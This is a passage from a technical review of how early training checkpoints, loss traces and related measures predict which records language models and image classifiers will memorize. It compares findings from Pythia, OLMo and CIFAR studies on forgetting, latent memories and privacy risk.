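Suppose a model gives 31 of the 32 true tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one a probability of 0.4, while a rival token at that position has 0.5. The sequence fails the exact test because of that one token. But if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the top one, it produces the exact text 29% of the time:

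$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{32} = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{32} (-\log p_t)\right)$$

The sum in the exponent is the total loss on the continuation, so the loss is a graded version of the exact test. Measuring the loss takes no extra computation, because one pass of the model over the true text gives both results.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes one such near miss, in which the model's first choices were right for 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The next true token was its second choice, and its output diverged from there, although the real text was the more probable continuation overall. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model failed the exact test on a passage from *The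 Great Gatsby*, yet had a 14% chance of producing it word for word and at least a 36% chance of producing it with small changes. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, allowing small changes raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%.

These figures describe finished models, where the strictness of the test may matter less than it does early in training. Biderman and colleagues found a large spike at a perfect match in the memorization scores of the 12-billion-parameter model. They had expected the scores to tail off smoothly, as if the model had a fixed chance of getting each further token right. They infer that a typical memorized sequence continues correctly well beyond the 32 tokens tested, so few of the final labels should depend on a single token. An early checkpoint may have many more sequences that are only partly learned.

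### How soon the losses separate

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed 128 sequences through the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 64 sequences that the finished model could reproduce and 64 that it could not. Half of each set appeared more than five times in the training data, and the other half appeared five times or fewer. They left out code and repetitive patterns, which a model can often complete without having memorized them.

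The next table shows their results for the one-billion-parameter model alongside the earliest checkpoint in Biderman and colleagues' test. A full Pythia run took about 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each.

| Training step | Sequences processed | Share of the run | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 million | 0.2% | The loss of frequent memorized sequences separates from the controls |
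| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.7% | The loss of rare memorized sequences separates |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 7% | The model predicts over 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences correctly |
| About 22,500 | 23 million | 16% | Earliest exact-match forecast by Biderman and colleagues |
| About 71,500 | 73 million | 50% | The gap in loss is widest, and almost half of the memorized sequences pass the exact test |

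The token figure is measured by giving the model the true text up to each position and checking its next choice, so one error does not affect later tokens. The share of correct tokens was a little over half as high for the control sequences. If the errors in memorized sequences were spread evenly and independently, a model that gets 80% of tokens right would recite all 32 less than once in a thousand tries. The exact test therefore detects learning very late.

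Eichin and colleagues conclude that a large part of memorization happens very early. The separation in loss is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because at step 1,000 the model had not yet trained on most of the rare sequences. One pass over this version of the data takes about 99,000 steps. If the copies are spread at random, each has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps, so a sequence with five copies has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once. At least 95% of the rare sequences had therefore not appeared by then, and a low loss on them must come from the text being predictable or resembling other text that the model had already learned.

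The second possibility fits what Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) observed in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* about rare memorized text in the same family of models. Much of the natural-language text in that set was legal or religious, and they suggest that the model picks up slight differences between many versions of similar passages. Such a passage counts as rare because its exact wording seldom occurs, even though the data contain many similar passages.

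For frequent sequences, the gap may partly reflect the number of copies. Eichin and colleagues split both the memorized sequences and the controls at five copies, which puts a sequence with ten copies in the same group as one with a thousand. By step 256, the model would have trained on the thousand-copy sequence about 2.6 times on average, and almost certainly would not have trained on the ten-copy one. If the memorized sequences have many more copies than the controls, their loss will fall sooner. Prashanth and colleagues found that for heavily duplicated text, the finished model's perplexity was nearly the same whether or not the model could recite the text. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong early signal unless copy counts explain some of it.

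The loss can still be useful as a forecast because, unlike the exact test, it can cover records that the model has not trained on yet. These include the 84% of sequences that Biderman and colleagues' first forecast could not cover. For such records, the loss works much like the base-model measurements before fine-tuning, by picking out text that the model is well prepared to learn.

A signal read before the model trains on a record may also pick out the wrong text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual tests would label as memorized by the largest OPT and Llama models were statistically common text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training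 data about 24% as often as endings of passages it had trained on. They argue that a claim of memorization needs a comparison with similar text that the model has never trained on. The early signal measures that baseline. It could predict that the model will recite a familiar prayer but miss a phone number, which has a high loss until the model trains on it.

### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

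Eichin and colleagues also investigated why the losses diverge, using a method adapted from *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025). The method divides the change in a model's behaviour at each training step among each sequence in the batch, momentum (which carries over part of the previous steps) and weight decay (which shrinks all parameters slightly).

Let $u^{\rho}_s$ be the change that cause $\rho$ contributes at step $s$, with the sign convention that training subtracts it from the parameters. Its effect on the loss of a sequence $x$ is

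$$\mathcal{I}^{\rho}_s(x) = -\,\Phi_s(x)^{\top} u^{\rho}_s = -\,\|\Phi_s(x)\| \times \|u^{\rho}_s\| \times \cos\left(\Phi_s(x), u^{\rho}_s\right)$$

The vector $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. With this averaging, the effects of all causes add up exactly to the change in loss, whereas using only the gradient at the starting point would give an approximate sum.

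The three factors are easy to interpret:

- Sensitivity, $\|\Phi_s(x)\|$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts when the parameters move.
- Update size, $\|u^{\rho}_s\|$, is how far the cause moves them.
- Alignment, the cosine, is how well the direction of that movement suits $x$. It runs from −1 to 1.

With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss on the sequence falls by 0.06. If the alignment is −0.1, the loss rises by 0.02. If the alignment is zero, even a large update leaves the loss unchanged.

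The most informative factor was self-alignment, which measures how closely the update from training on a sequence follows the direction that would help that sequence most. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, it would always be close to 1, because the update follows the sequence's own gradient. AdamW, the optimizer used in this analysis, divides each parameter's movement by the recent typical size of its gradients, which turns the update away from that direction. In the one-billion-parameter model, self-alignment settled at 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Relative to the size of the update, a memorized sequence therefore benefits more from being trained on than an ordinary one does.

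Eichin and colleagues measured this by inserting the sampled sequences into a simulated batch at each checkpoint and computing the update that would follow, so they did not have to wait for a sequence to come up in training. The simulation is approximate because the Pythia developers did not save the optimizer's internal state. Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the typical gradient sizes from 256 other sequences.

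This approach is similar to that of Borkar and colleagues, who measure the one-step loss change before fine-tuning. However, this approach takes its features from checkpoints of the target run, so it requires training part of that run first.

### What the extra features add

Eichin and colleagues tested prediction with a simple linear classifier. Its inputs were the loss and five new features: sensitivity, update size, self-alignment, alignment with updates from other training data, and alignment with updates from weight decay. They split the 128 sequences into six parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other five. Each forecast used a single checkpoint, as a developer partway through a run would have to. Guessing would be right half the time.

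| Model | Training step | Loss only | New features only | Loss and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Up to 256 | 67–69% | 67–69% | 67–69% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 84.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| 1 billion | 40,000 | — | — | 96.1% |
| 6.9 billion | 10,000 | 77.3% | — | 88.3% |

At step 10,000, the loss alone gives 108 correct answers out of 128 in the smaller model, and adding the extra features raises this to 116. This gain could be partly luck. For example, if the features corrected 14 wrong answers but made 6 correct ones wrong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than one test in ten.

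For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the gain is 14 sequences, and it persists until the final checkpoint, when the loss-only classifier catches up. Larger models predict all text better, so the controls' losses are closer to those of the memorized sequences, and loss is less useful for telling the two groups apart. Sensitivity seemed to be the most useful addition early in training. Because of the computation required, Eichin and colleagues did not run the analysis on the 12-billion-parameter model, on which the main negative result is based.

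The labels also add uncertainty. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the listed sequences. At that rate, 6 to 13 labels in a set of 64 would be doubtful, about as many as the 12 errors the combined classifier made at step 10,000. By step 40,000 it made only five errors, so it must have classified at least some of the doubtful sequences as memorized. This would be expected if those sequences miss an exact match by only a token or so and still have a very low loss. The labels for the smallest model may have a further problem. Prashanth and colleagues excluded this 160-million-parameter model from their own study because its list of memorized sequences looked anomalous, possibly due to a bug.

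The choice of controls could inflate the later results. The control sequences came from the tail of the shuffled training data, which Eichin and colleagues describe as unseen by every checkpoint except the last. The memorized sequences came from a list that covers the whole dataset. By step 40,000, the model was about 40% of the way through its first pass, so it had trained on many of the memorized sequences but few of the rare controls. Some of the 96.1% may come from distinguishing sequences the model had trained on from those it hadn't, which is a different and easier task. The problem is smaller at step 10,000 and for frequent controls, which have copies elsewhere in the data.

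### From a balanced sample to a real dataset

The finished model memorizes half of the sequences in the sample but only a small percentage of real training data, so the classifier's precision would be much lower in practice.

Suppose that the classifier at step 10,000 correctly identifies 90.6% of memorized sequences and 90.6% of the others. Eichin and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the equal split is an assumption. Take 100,000 sequences of which the finished model will memorize 1%:

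| | Memorized | Not memorized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 906 | 9,306 | 10,212 |
| Not flagged | 94 | 89,694 | 89,788 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

At a 1% base rate, precision is 906 out of 10,212, or about 9%. At Pythia-12B's actual base rate of 1.62%, it would be about 14%. An accuracy of 96.1% at step 40,000 would raise precision to about 20% at the 1% base rate, but by then 28% of the training run is over. The exact test at Biderman and colleagues' first checkpoint had 92% precision and 50% recall.

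Whether the classifier or the exact test is better depends on how many records the developer has to check. For the whole Pythia training run, the classifier would flag about 15 million of the 146 million sequences, far too many to review. But a developer may need to check only a small, sensitive part of the data, such as 10,000 records of which the model will memorize 100. The classifier would then flag about 1,020 records and catch 91. The exact test would flag about 54 and catch 50, but only if the model had already trained on all 10,000. For medical files or private email, removing about a thousand records to prevent the model from memorizing 91 is reasonable, so a precision of 9% would not rule the classifier out.

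A stricter threshold might keep most of the recall and raise far fewer false alarms, but 64 controls are too few to tell. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show that a test calibrated on $N$ comparison sequences cannot certify a false-positive rate below $1/(N+1)$, which is 1.5% with 64 controls. The exact test wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of non-memorized sequences, so 64 controls cannot show whether a forecast from the loss comes close to that rate.

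Prashanth and colleagues came closest to testing prediction at a realistic base rate. They trained classifiers on text statistics, duplicate counts and perplexity, and tested them on a random sample of the training data. Precision was low for rare sequences. Their perplexity came from fully trained models, so a classifier using an early checkpoint would have to do better on rare text with less information.

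Unlike the exact test, the classifier also needs labels. Eichin and colleagues took theirs from the finished model, which a developer in the middle of a first run doesn't have. The labels could come from an earlier or smaller model, as Borkar and colleagues' do in fine-tuning. But Eichin and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same model, so it is unknown whether the rules it learned would work on another model.

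Computation is a constraint mainly for the new features. Measuring the loss on the first 64 tokens of every sequence takes about 1% of the training run's computation at each checkpoint. For the averaged gradient, Eichin and colleagues evaluated each sequence at 100 points between the old and new parameters, with a forward and a backward pass at each point. Doing this for the whole dataset at a single checkpoint would take two to three times as much computation as the full training run, which they call infeasible. Fewer points might be enough. In *ExPLAIND*, ten points reproduced over 99% of the decisions of two small image classifiers, but only 75% of those of a small language-style model trained on arithmetic. For a few thousand sensitive records, using 100 points would be feasible.

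The negative result therefore depends partly on the measure. A checkpoint less than halfway to Biderman and colleagues' earliest one already contains information about later memorization that the exact test discards, and the loss recovers much of it without extra computation. Eichin and colleagues have not shown that the loss identifies the half of later-memorized sequences that the exact test missed, and they describe their prediction test as a proof of concept. A direct comparison would rank the same 23 million sequences by their loss at the first checkpoint and count how many a developer must flag to raise recall from 50% to, say, 90%. If that is a few percent of the data, early checkpoints predict memorization much better than the exact test suggested. If it is a tenth, as the balanced sample implies, they are useful only for screening records that a developer already has reason to worry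 about.

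## Do records memorized early stay memorized?

A more sensitive signal, such as the loss, is useful for forecasting only if what a model memorizes early lasts until the end of training. It also matters how much the model memorizes later. Suppose a model has memorized $E$ records at an early checkpoint, keeps a share $s$ of them, and memorizes $N$ others by the end. A developer who flags the $E$ records gets

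$$\text{precision} = s, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{sE}{sE + N}$$

Forgetting therefore causes false alarms, and late memorization causes misses. In Biderman and colleagues' test on Pythia, the misses far outnumbered the false alarms.

### The forgetting curve

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how a language model forgets text that it trains on only once. They paused training, trained the model once on a batch from outside its training set, and then resumed training on the original data. They then tracked the share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly, which fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. They call the lowest value of this share the forgetting baseline. Among models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, larger models had higher baselines. The baseline hardly depended on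 whether the batch came in the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by only about a percentage point.

This baseline includes tokens that the model would have predicted correctly without training on the batch. Larger models predict more of these, so the baseline's rise with model size doesn't prove that larger models retain more of the batch. In many of the experiments, the model also continued to forget the batch after the share of correct tokens had levelled off. Its perplexity on the batch kept rising, which means that it was assigning the text lower and lower probability.

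### Forgetting and re-memorization

*Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024) followed individual sequences through the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. It took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents and ran the 32-token recitation test on them at 112 evenly spaced checkpoints. Of these sequences, 44,559 passed at one or more checkpoints, but only 26,423 passed on the finished model. Only 1,127 passed at every checkpoint after the start of training.

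Of the sequences that the model could recite at the end of training, the number it could already recite grew by about 670 per checkpoint in the first fifth of training and then by about 90 per checkpoint, until it jumped by 4,177 at the last one. Leybzon and Kervadec found a similar jump when they instead chose the sequences that the model could recite three quarters of the way through, so the jump isn't specific to the end of training. It occurs because some sequences pass the test at any given checkpoint and fail it at the next.

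Sequences memorized early were the most likely to stay memorized. The first trained checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through the run, could recite 3,096 sequences, and the finished model could recite all but 188 of them. As a forecast of what the finished model would memorize, this checkpoint has a precision of 94% and a recall of 11%. The model could also recite nearly half of these early sequences at every checkpoint in the last 80% of training, compared with only about a fifth of the sequences it could recite at the tenth checkpoint.

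However, many of these sequences were probably not unique records. If the data were shuffled, the model had trained on only about 10,800 of the sampled documents by the first checkpoint. At the finished model's memorization rate of 2.19%, it should have recited about 240 of them, not 3,096. Most of the early sequences must therefore be predictable or have copies elsewhere in the data. This is more likely because the sample is taken from the openings of documents, which are often licence notices and standard headers. Leybzon and Kervadec removed duplicates within their sample, but a sequence could still have copies in the rest of the training data.

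The forgetting was mostly temporary. Of the 24,687 sequences that the model could recite three quarters of the way through training, it failed on 4,538 at the next checkpoint, but it later recited all but 102 of those again. Another 4,722 sequences were new compared with the previous checkpoint, but the model had recited all but 129 of them earlier in training.

This turnover limits any forecast from a single checkpoint. Even the second-to-last checkpoint, at 99% of training, missed 16% of the sequences that the finished model could recite. A developer could do better by keeping a cumulative list of everything the model has recited so far. Such a list contained half of the final sequences by the time training was 6% complete. However, it would also produce more false alarms, and its precision would be 59% by the end of the run.

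Leybzon and Kervadec point out that the model seemed to have completely forgotten some sequences, producing entirely different text, before it reproduced them again. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because a single wrong token can change all the text after it. Measuring the loss on the true text at each checkpoint would show whether the memory had faded.

### Memories that return

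Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for memories that persist when a model appears to have forgotten the text. They tested Pythia 1B and Amber on sequences that the model had trained on once, early in the run. They excluded sequences that compression could shrink by more than a fifth, which removed simple repeated patterns. They measured memorization by counting the token edits needed to turn the model's 64-token continuation into the true one, rather than requiring an exact match.

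The number of edits each sequence needed fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, but the average showed no trend, and the spread between sequences did not grow. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

To test whether the memories were already present at step 10,000, they added a small amount of random noise to every parameter of that checkpoint. They did this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each sequence. The noisy models reproduced many of the latent sequences about as well as the later checkpoint did. Picking the best of 200 attempts does not explain the result, because the same procedure failed for text the model had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model also did not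 reliably recover the sequences.

Latent memories cause misses, because a recitation test at the early checkpoint would not flag these records. They also complicate the count of false alarms, because if a developer flags a record early and the finished model fails to recite it, someone who can alter the model's parameters may still be able to recover it. Duan and colleagues found that latent sequences had a much lower loss than other sequences, so a developer could use the loss to look for them. They do not report how many low-loss sequences never become recitable, which would determine the number of false alarms.

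It is less certain that these memories came from a single exposure. Duan and colleagues counted a training sequence as a repeat only if it shared an unbroken run of at least 30 tokens with the text. Their examples include an automatic reply in Spanish from a support chat and a blog's disclaimer. Both kinds of text tend to exist in many slightly different versions, and a model could relearn the text from versions that share no 30-token run with it.

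Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested directly whether related text can cause a model to output a record it has memorized. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia passages to which they had added email addresses, each only once. After every tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from the web and searched its output for the addresses. Up to a third of the memorized addresses were missing from the output at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them and appeared only at a later one. They call this assisted memorization.

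They found 177 such cases, then retrained the model after removing text with similar names from the data it had seen just before it began producing each address. The model no longer produced 167 of the 177 addresses. Training on one person's name can make a model start to reveal the address of someone with a similar name. No test of an early checkpoint could catch every case of assisted memorization, because it depends on data the model has not yet seen. When the researchers repeated the training for four addresses with different data, the model produced the address in only 36% of the trials.

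### What fades without further exposure

Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively advise developers to put sensitive data in the middle of training, where they saw the least growth in memorization. But they did not know when OLMo had trained on each sequence, so their results cannot show the effect of moving data to a different point in training. They called for controlled experiments. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) later ran such experiments in *Hubble*. They trained six models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions during only one half or one quarter of each run. Some texts appeared once and others up to 256 times.

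When the texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not memorize them. Intermediate checkpoints showed that memorization faded once the insertions stopped. When the texts were inserted only in the last quarter, the finished model memorized more than a model that had received the same texts throughout training. A forecast made a quarter of the way through training would therefore have wrongly flagged the early texts and missed the late ones. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

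Continued exposure may explain why this result differs from the durable early memorization in OLMo. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so the models had no other copies to learn from. Much of the text that OLMo could recite early probably kept recurring in its training data. If so, the precision of over 90% that early checkpoints achieve on ordinary training data may not apply to a unique medical record that the model never sees again. False alarms would then be most common among the records that developers most want to protect.

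Recency also matters in larger models. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) tracked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through pretraining and the cooldown, a final phase with new data and a falling learning rate (the step size). The model could reproduce the cooldown data much more readily than earlier data, despite training on the cooldown data fewer times. Testing a checkpoint from before the cooldown would miss these records.

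The same work found that merging models can also cause misses. The developers averaged the parameters of several trained models to make the final one, which often reproduced more training text than any of them, even though its loss suggested less overfitting. Averaging may cancel some of the random parameter changes that hide latent memories. A developer who plans to merge models therefore cannot rely on tests of the separate models, and the merged model's loss may wrongly suggest that it memorized less.

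### How the learning rate affects retention

Tests of a finished model can miss how much it forgot during training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with a small part of the data replaced. They put new documents into matched pairs and inserted one from each pair at random. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replacements, so it showed how well the model would have predicted each document without the replacements.

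The effect of inserting a document is the gain in its average log-likelihood per token minus its partner's gain. The table below gives the results for documents the model saw once. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| When the model saw the document | Peak effect | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

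Because the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 23,852 updates, early documents left stronger traces than late ones, but later training erased most of the early traces and little of the late ones. These two effects almost cancelled out in the finished model. The measurements probably understate how much was erased, because the first one came an average of 495 updates after the exposure.

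These traces are far too small for the model to recite most documents. Over all documents seen once, the average effect was 0.022 per token, which would only about double the probability of a given 32-token continuation. Measuring the effect soon after exposure would still overstate what remains at the end of training, especially for documents seen early.

The learning rate seems to affect forgetting more than the model's stage of training does. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and the forgetting curves from different points in the run overlapped completely. A model with a constant learning rate still forgets older data more than recent data, but it doesn't forget faster or more slowly as training goes on.

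Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a way to calculate which part of a run the model will retain best. Their re-evaluation curve is the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order in which the model saw the batches. A dip in the curve marks data that the model has retained well. With the AdamW optimizer, the final parameters are a weighted average of all the updates. In a run of $T$ steps, the weight of update $i$ is

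$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Each step shrinks the contribution of the earlier ones. In a run of 10,000 steps with $\eta\lambda$ fixed at 1/2,000, an update made 2,000 steps before the end counts 37% as much as the last one, and an update made 8,000 steps before the end counts 2% as much.

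If the learning rate instead drops to a hundredth of its value at step 7,000, the updates just before the drop have nearly 100 times the weight of those at the end of training, because later steps are too small to overwrite them. Bergsma and colleagues tested such a schedule, and the finished model did best on data from before the drop. A model therefore doesn't always retain the most recent data best.

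The weights alone overstate the influence of early updates, because the rest of the model keeps changing after them. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with a factor that grows during training. Their formula needs only the planned settings, so a developer could estimate before the run how well an early reading is likely to hold. But it predicts average loss for a part of the run and cannot identify which records the model will recite.

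### Training for many epochs

When training repeats the whole dataset, the model has little time to forget a record before seeing it again. Zhang and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization at several points in training runs of 60 epochs. On RealNews, a collection of news articles, this score rose at every measurement for about 59% of the documents, and it fell significantly for none. The models began to overfit at around epoch 5. By the end of training, they correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in the articles they had trained on, compared with 31.1% in new articles.

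In this setting, a document with a high score early on is likely to keep it, so forgetting should cause few false alarms. Misses are the greater danger because a document may be below the developer's threshold at epoch 5 and well above it at epoch 60. Ranking the documents by score could partly solve this problem, but only if their scores rise at similar rates.

Averaging over many models also hides changes within any one run. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) followed individual tokens as models trained repeatedly on the same strings. The models often got tokens wrong that they had earlier predicted correctly, and recall stabilized only around epoch 20. Fang and colleagues likewise counted cases of forgetting in diffusion models, although some of these may be due to chance. A developer with only one run should therefore compare several successive measurements of a record before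 judging that it is unlikely to be memorized.

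## Are the records at risk learned first or last?

A developer who ranks records by early loss needs to know which end of the ranking to inspect, because the wrong choice would mean inspecting the safest records. Studies of classifiers suggest that records with a high early loss are most at risk. Dentan and colleagues, for example, pause fine-tuning and flag the records whose labels fit badly with what the model has learned so far. Studies of models that generate text or images mostly suggest the opposite. Eichin and colleagues found a lower early loss for sequences that Pythia models later memorized. Borkar and colleagues found that a large drop in loss after one training step often marks a sequence that the model will memorize, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that diffusion models copy typical records first.

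### Loss traces in classifiers

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, tested whether loss traces could replace LiRA's shadow models. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and recorded the loss of every image after each epoch. They then ran LiRA with 256 shadow models, at a threshold that wrongly flags one in a thousand images not used in training. It flagged 2,435 of the training images (9.7%), which they counted as vulnerable.

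Their score is the interquartile range of the trace, the distance between its 75th and 25th percentiles:

$$\text{LT-IQR}(x) = Q_{0.75}\left(\ell_1(x), \dots, \ell_{100}(x)\right) - Q_{0.25}\left(\ell_1(x), \dots, \ell_{100}(x)\right)$$

An image whose loss is 2.0 for 50 epochs and 0.1 for the other 50 scores 1.9. An image whose loss falls to 0.1 by epoch 10 scores zero, because both percentiles are 0.1. An image whose loss never falls also scores zero. The score is therefore highest for images that the model fits late, but early enough that low losses make up at least a quarter of the trace.

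The next table compares this ranking with a ranking by final loss, highest first.

| Share of images flagged | Precision, loss trace | Recall, loss trace | Precision, final loss | Recall, final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 9% | 21% | 2% |
| 3% | 83% | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 76% | 39% | 20% | 10% |

Recall in the first row could not have exceeded about 10%, because there were ten times as many vulnerable images as flagged ones. Precision at 1% was also high on two other image datasets, 97% for CIFAR-100 and 94% for CINIC-10, although 24% of all CIFAR-100 images were vulnerable. Catching about 90% of the vulnerable images required flagging about 20% of the dataset. Pollock and colleagues have no principled way to set a cut-off, so a developer can rank records by risk but can't tell how far down the ranking the vulnerable ones extend.

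The precision was about the same when they counted all images vulnerable to at least one of three attacks, including LiRA. But other attacks may expose other records. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little overlap between the CIFAR-10 images that LiRA detected and those that two other attacks detected at the same false-positive rate.

Saving the losses that training already computes added no measurable time, with an epoch taking 21.1 seconds instead of 20.9. But training usually alters the images at random, by flipping or cropping them, which makes these losses noisier. In their main experiments, Pollock and colleagues instead measured the loss on the unaltered images, which takes an extra pass through the model. This made each epoch about a fifth longer, at 24.8 seconds, but still added far less time than training 256 more models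 would.

### Outliers that the model fits in the end

A high early loss was only part of what made an image vulnerable. Pollock and colleagues picked two groups of 100 images with a high loss at epoch 11. The loss later fell to nearly zero in one group and stayed relatively high in the other. LiRA exposed 29% of the images that the model eventually fitted but only 12% of those it did not. Pollock and colleagues give the average as 5%, although in their main experiment the figure for all training images was 9.7%. Compared with 9.7%, outliers that the model never fits are hardly more vulnerable than other images.

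The two groups were chosen to look alike at epoch 11, and their later losses separated them. A developer who stopped at epoch 11 and flagged both groups would have had a precision of about 20%.

Other summaries of the loss trace support this. The mean loss over all epochs worked about as well as the interquartile range, with 91% precision for the top 1% of CIFAR-10 images. Precision was only 51% for the loss at one early epoch minus the final loss, and 42% for the highest single loss. Losses fluctuate from epoch to epoch, so a single early loss is a poor substitute for the full trace, even when the developer also knows the final loss.

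### Cumulative loss and learning events

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up a record's losses over the whole run:

$$\text{CSL}(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(\theta_t; x)$$

This cumulative sample loss is low for an ordinary photograph of a peacock, which the model learns within a few epochs, and high for an unusual one, whose loss takes much longer to fall. Ravikumar and colleagues compared it with Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, which is counterfactual memorization with performance measured as the probability of a correct answer. The table gives the correlations between the two, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

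| Measure | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Number of times forgotten | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Correlations usually shrink within a group of similar records, which would explain some of the drop among the most memorized images. Still, a correlation of 0.21 means that cumulative loss identifies the broad group at risk much better than it ranks the records within it.

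They also prove a bound on the average memorization score of a group of records:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mem}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{CSL}] + \beta - \xi}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $\beta$ limits how much removing one record can change any loss, and $\xi$ is an offset that brings the sum into the right range. The bound guarantees that a group with low cumulative loss has low average memorization, but a group with high cumulative loss may or may not be memorized. For example, outliers that the model never fits have high loss but little memorization.

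Other researchers count events instead of adding up losses. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, describe a family of such measures, which average some quantity $\phi$ over the epochs:

$$\text{event}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi(\theta_t; x)$$

If $\phi$ is 1 when the model classifies the record correctly and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of epochs in which it was correct. If $\phi$ is the model's confidence, the result is the average confidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that a developer can count correct epochs during a single run, whereas the related consistency score requires training many models. Do and colleagues also show that a seller in an online data marketplace can manipulate memorization scores by altering images, without knowing exactly how the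 marketplace calculates the scores. A ranking of this kind could therefore fill up with records that someone designed to look important.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, use the training step from which a record stays correctly classified:

$$\text{step}(x) = \min\left\{j : f_k(x) = y \text{ for all } k \ge j\right\}$$

If a model classifies a record correctly at epochs 3, 4 and 7 to 50, but not at 5 and 6, the record's learning event is at epoch 7. On CIFAR-100, the epoch of the learning event had a correlation of 0.81 with an estimate of the memorization score from 250 models. The relationship was weaker when measured by retraining without one image at a time, which is closer to the definition of the score. That check covered only 150 images, with a single model trained without each, so chance differences between models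 probably explain some of the weakness.

It matters whether the record stays correctly classified. Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label and tried to find them, since a classifier can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it. Cumulative loss had an ROC-AUC of 0.985, while the first epoch at which the model gave the assigned label had an ROC-AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

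### What a partial trace can show

A developer can't tell from these results how well a partial trace would work. Pollock and colleagues plot the distribution of their score at several points in training. Most images have similar scores until about epoch 30, and high scores stand out more clearly between epochs 30 and 80. But Pollock and colleagues don't report how many of the top-ranked images at epoch 30 are vulnerable at epoch 100.

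The interquartile range works poorly early in training. In the example above, the model fits the image at epoch 50, but the image would score zero until about epoch 67, when low losses first make up a quarter of its trace. Until then, it would have the same score as an image that the model never fits.

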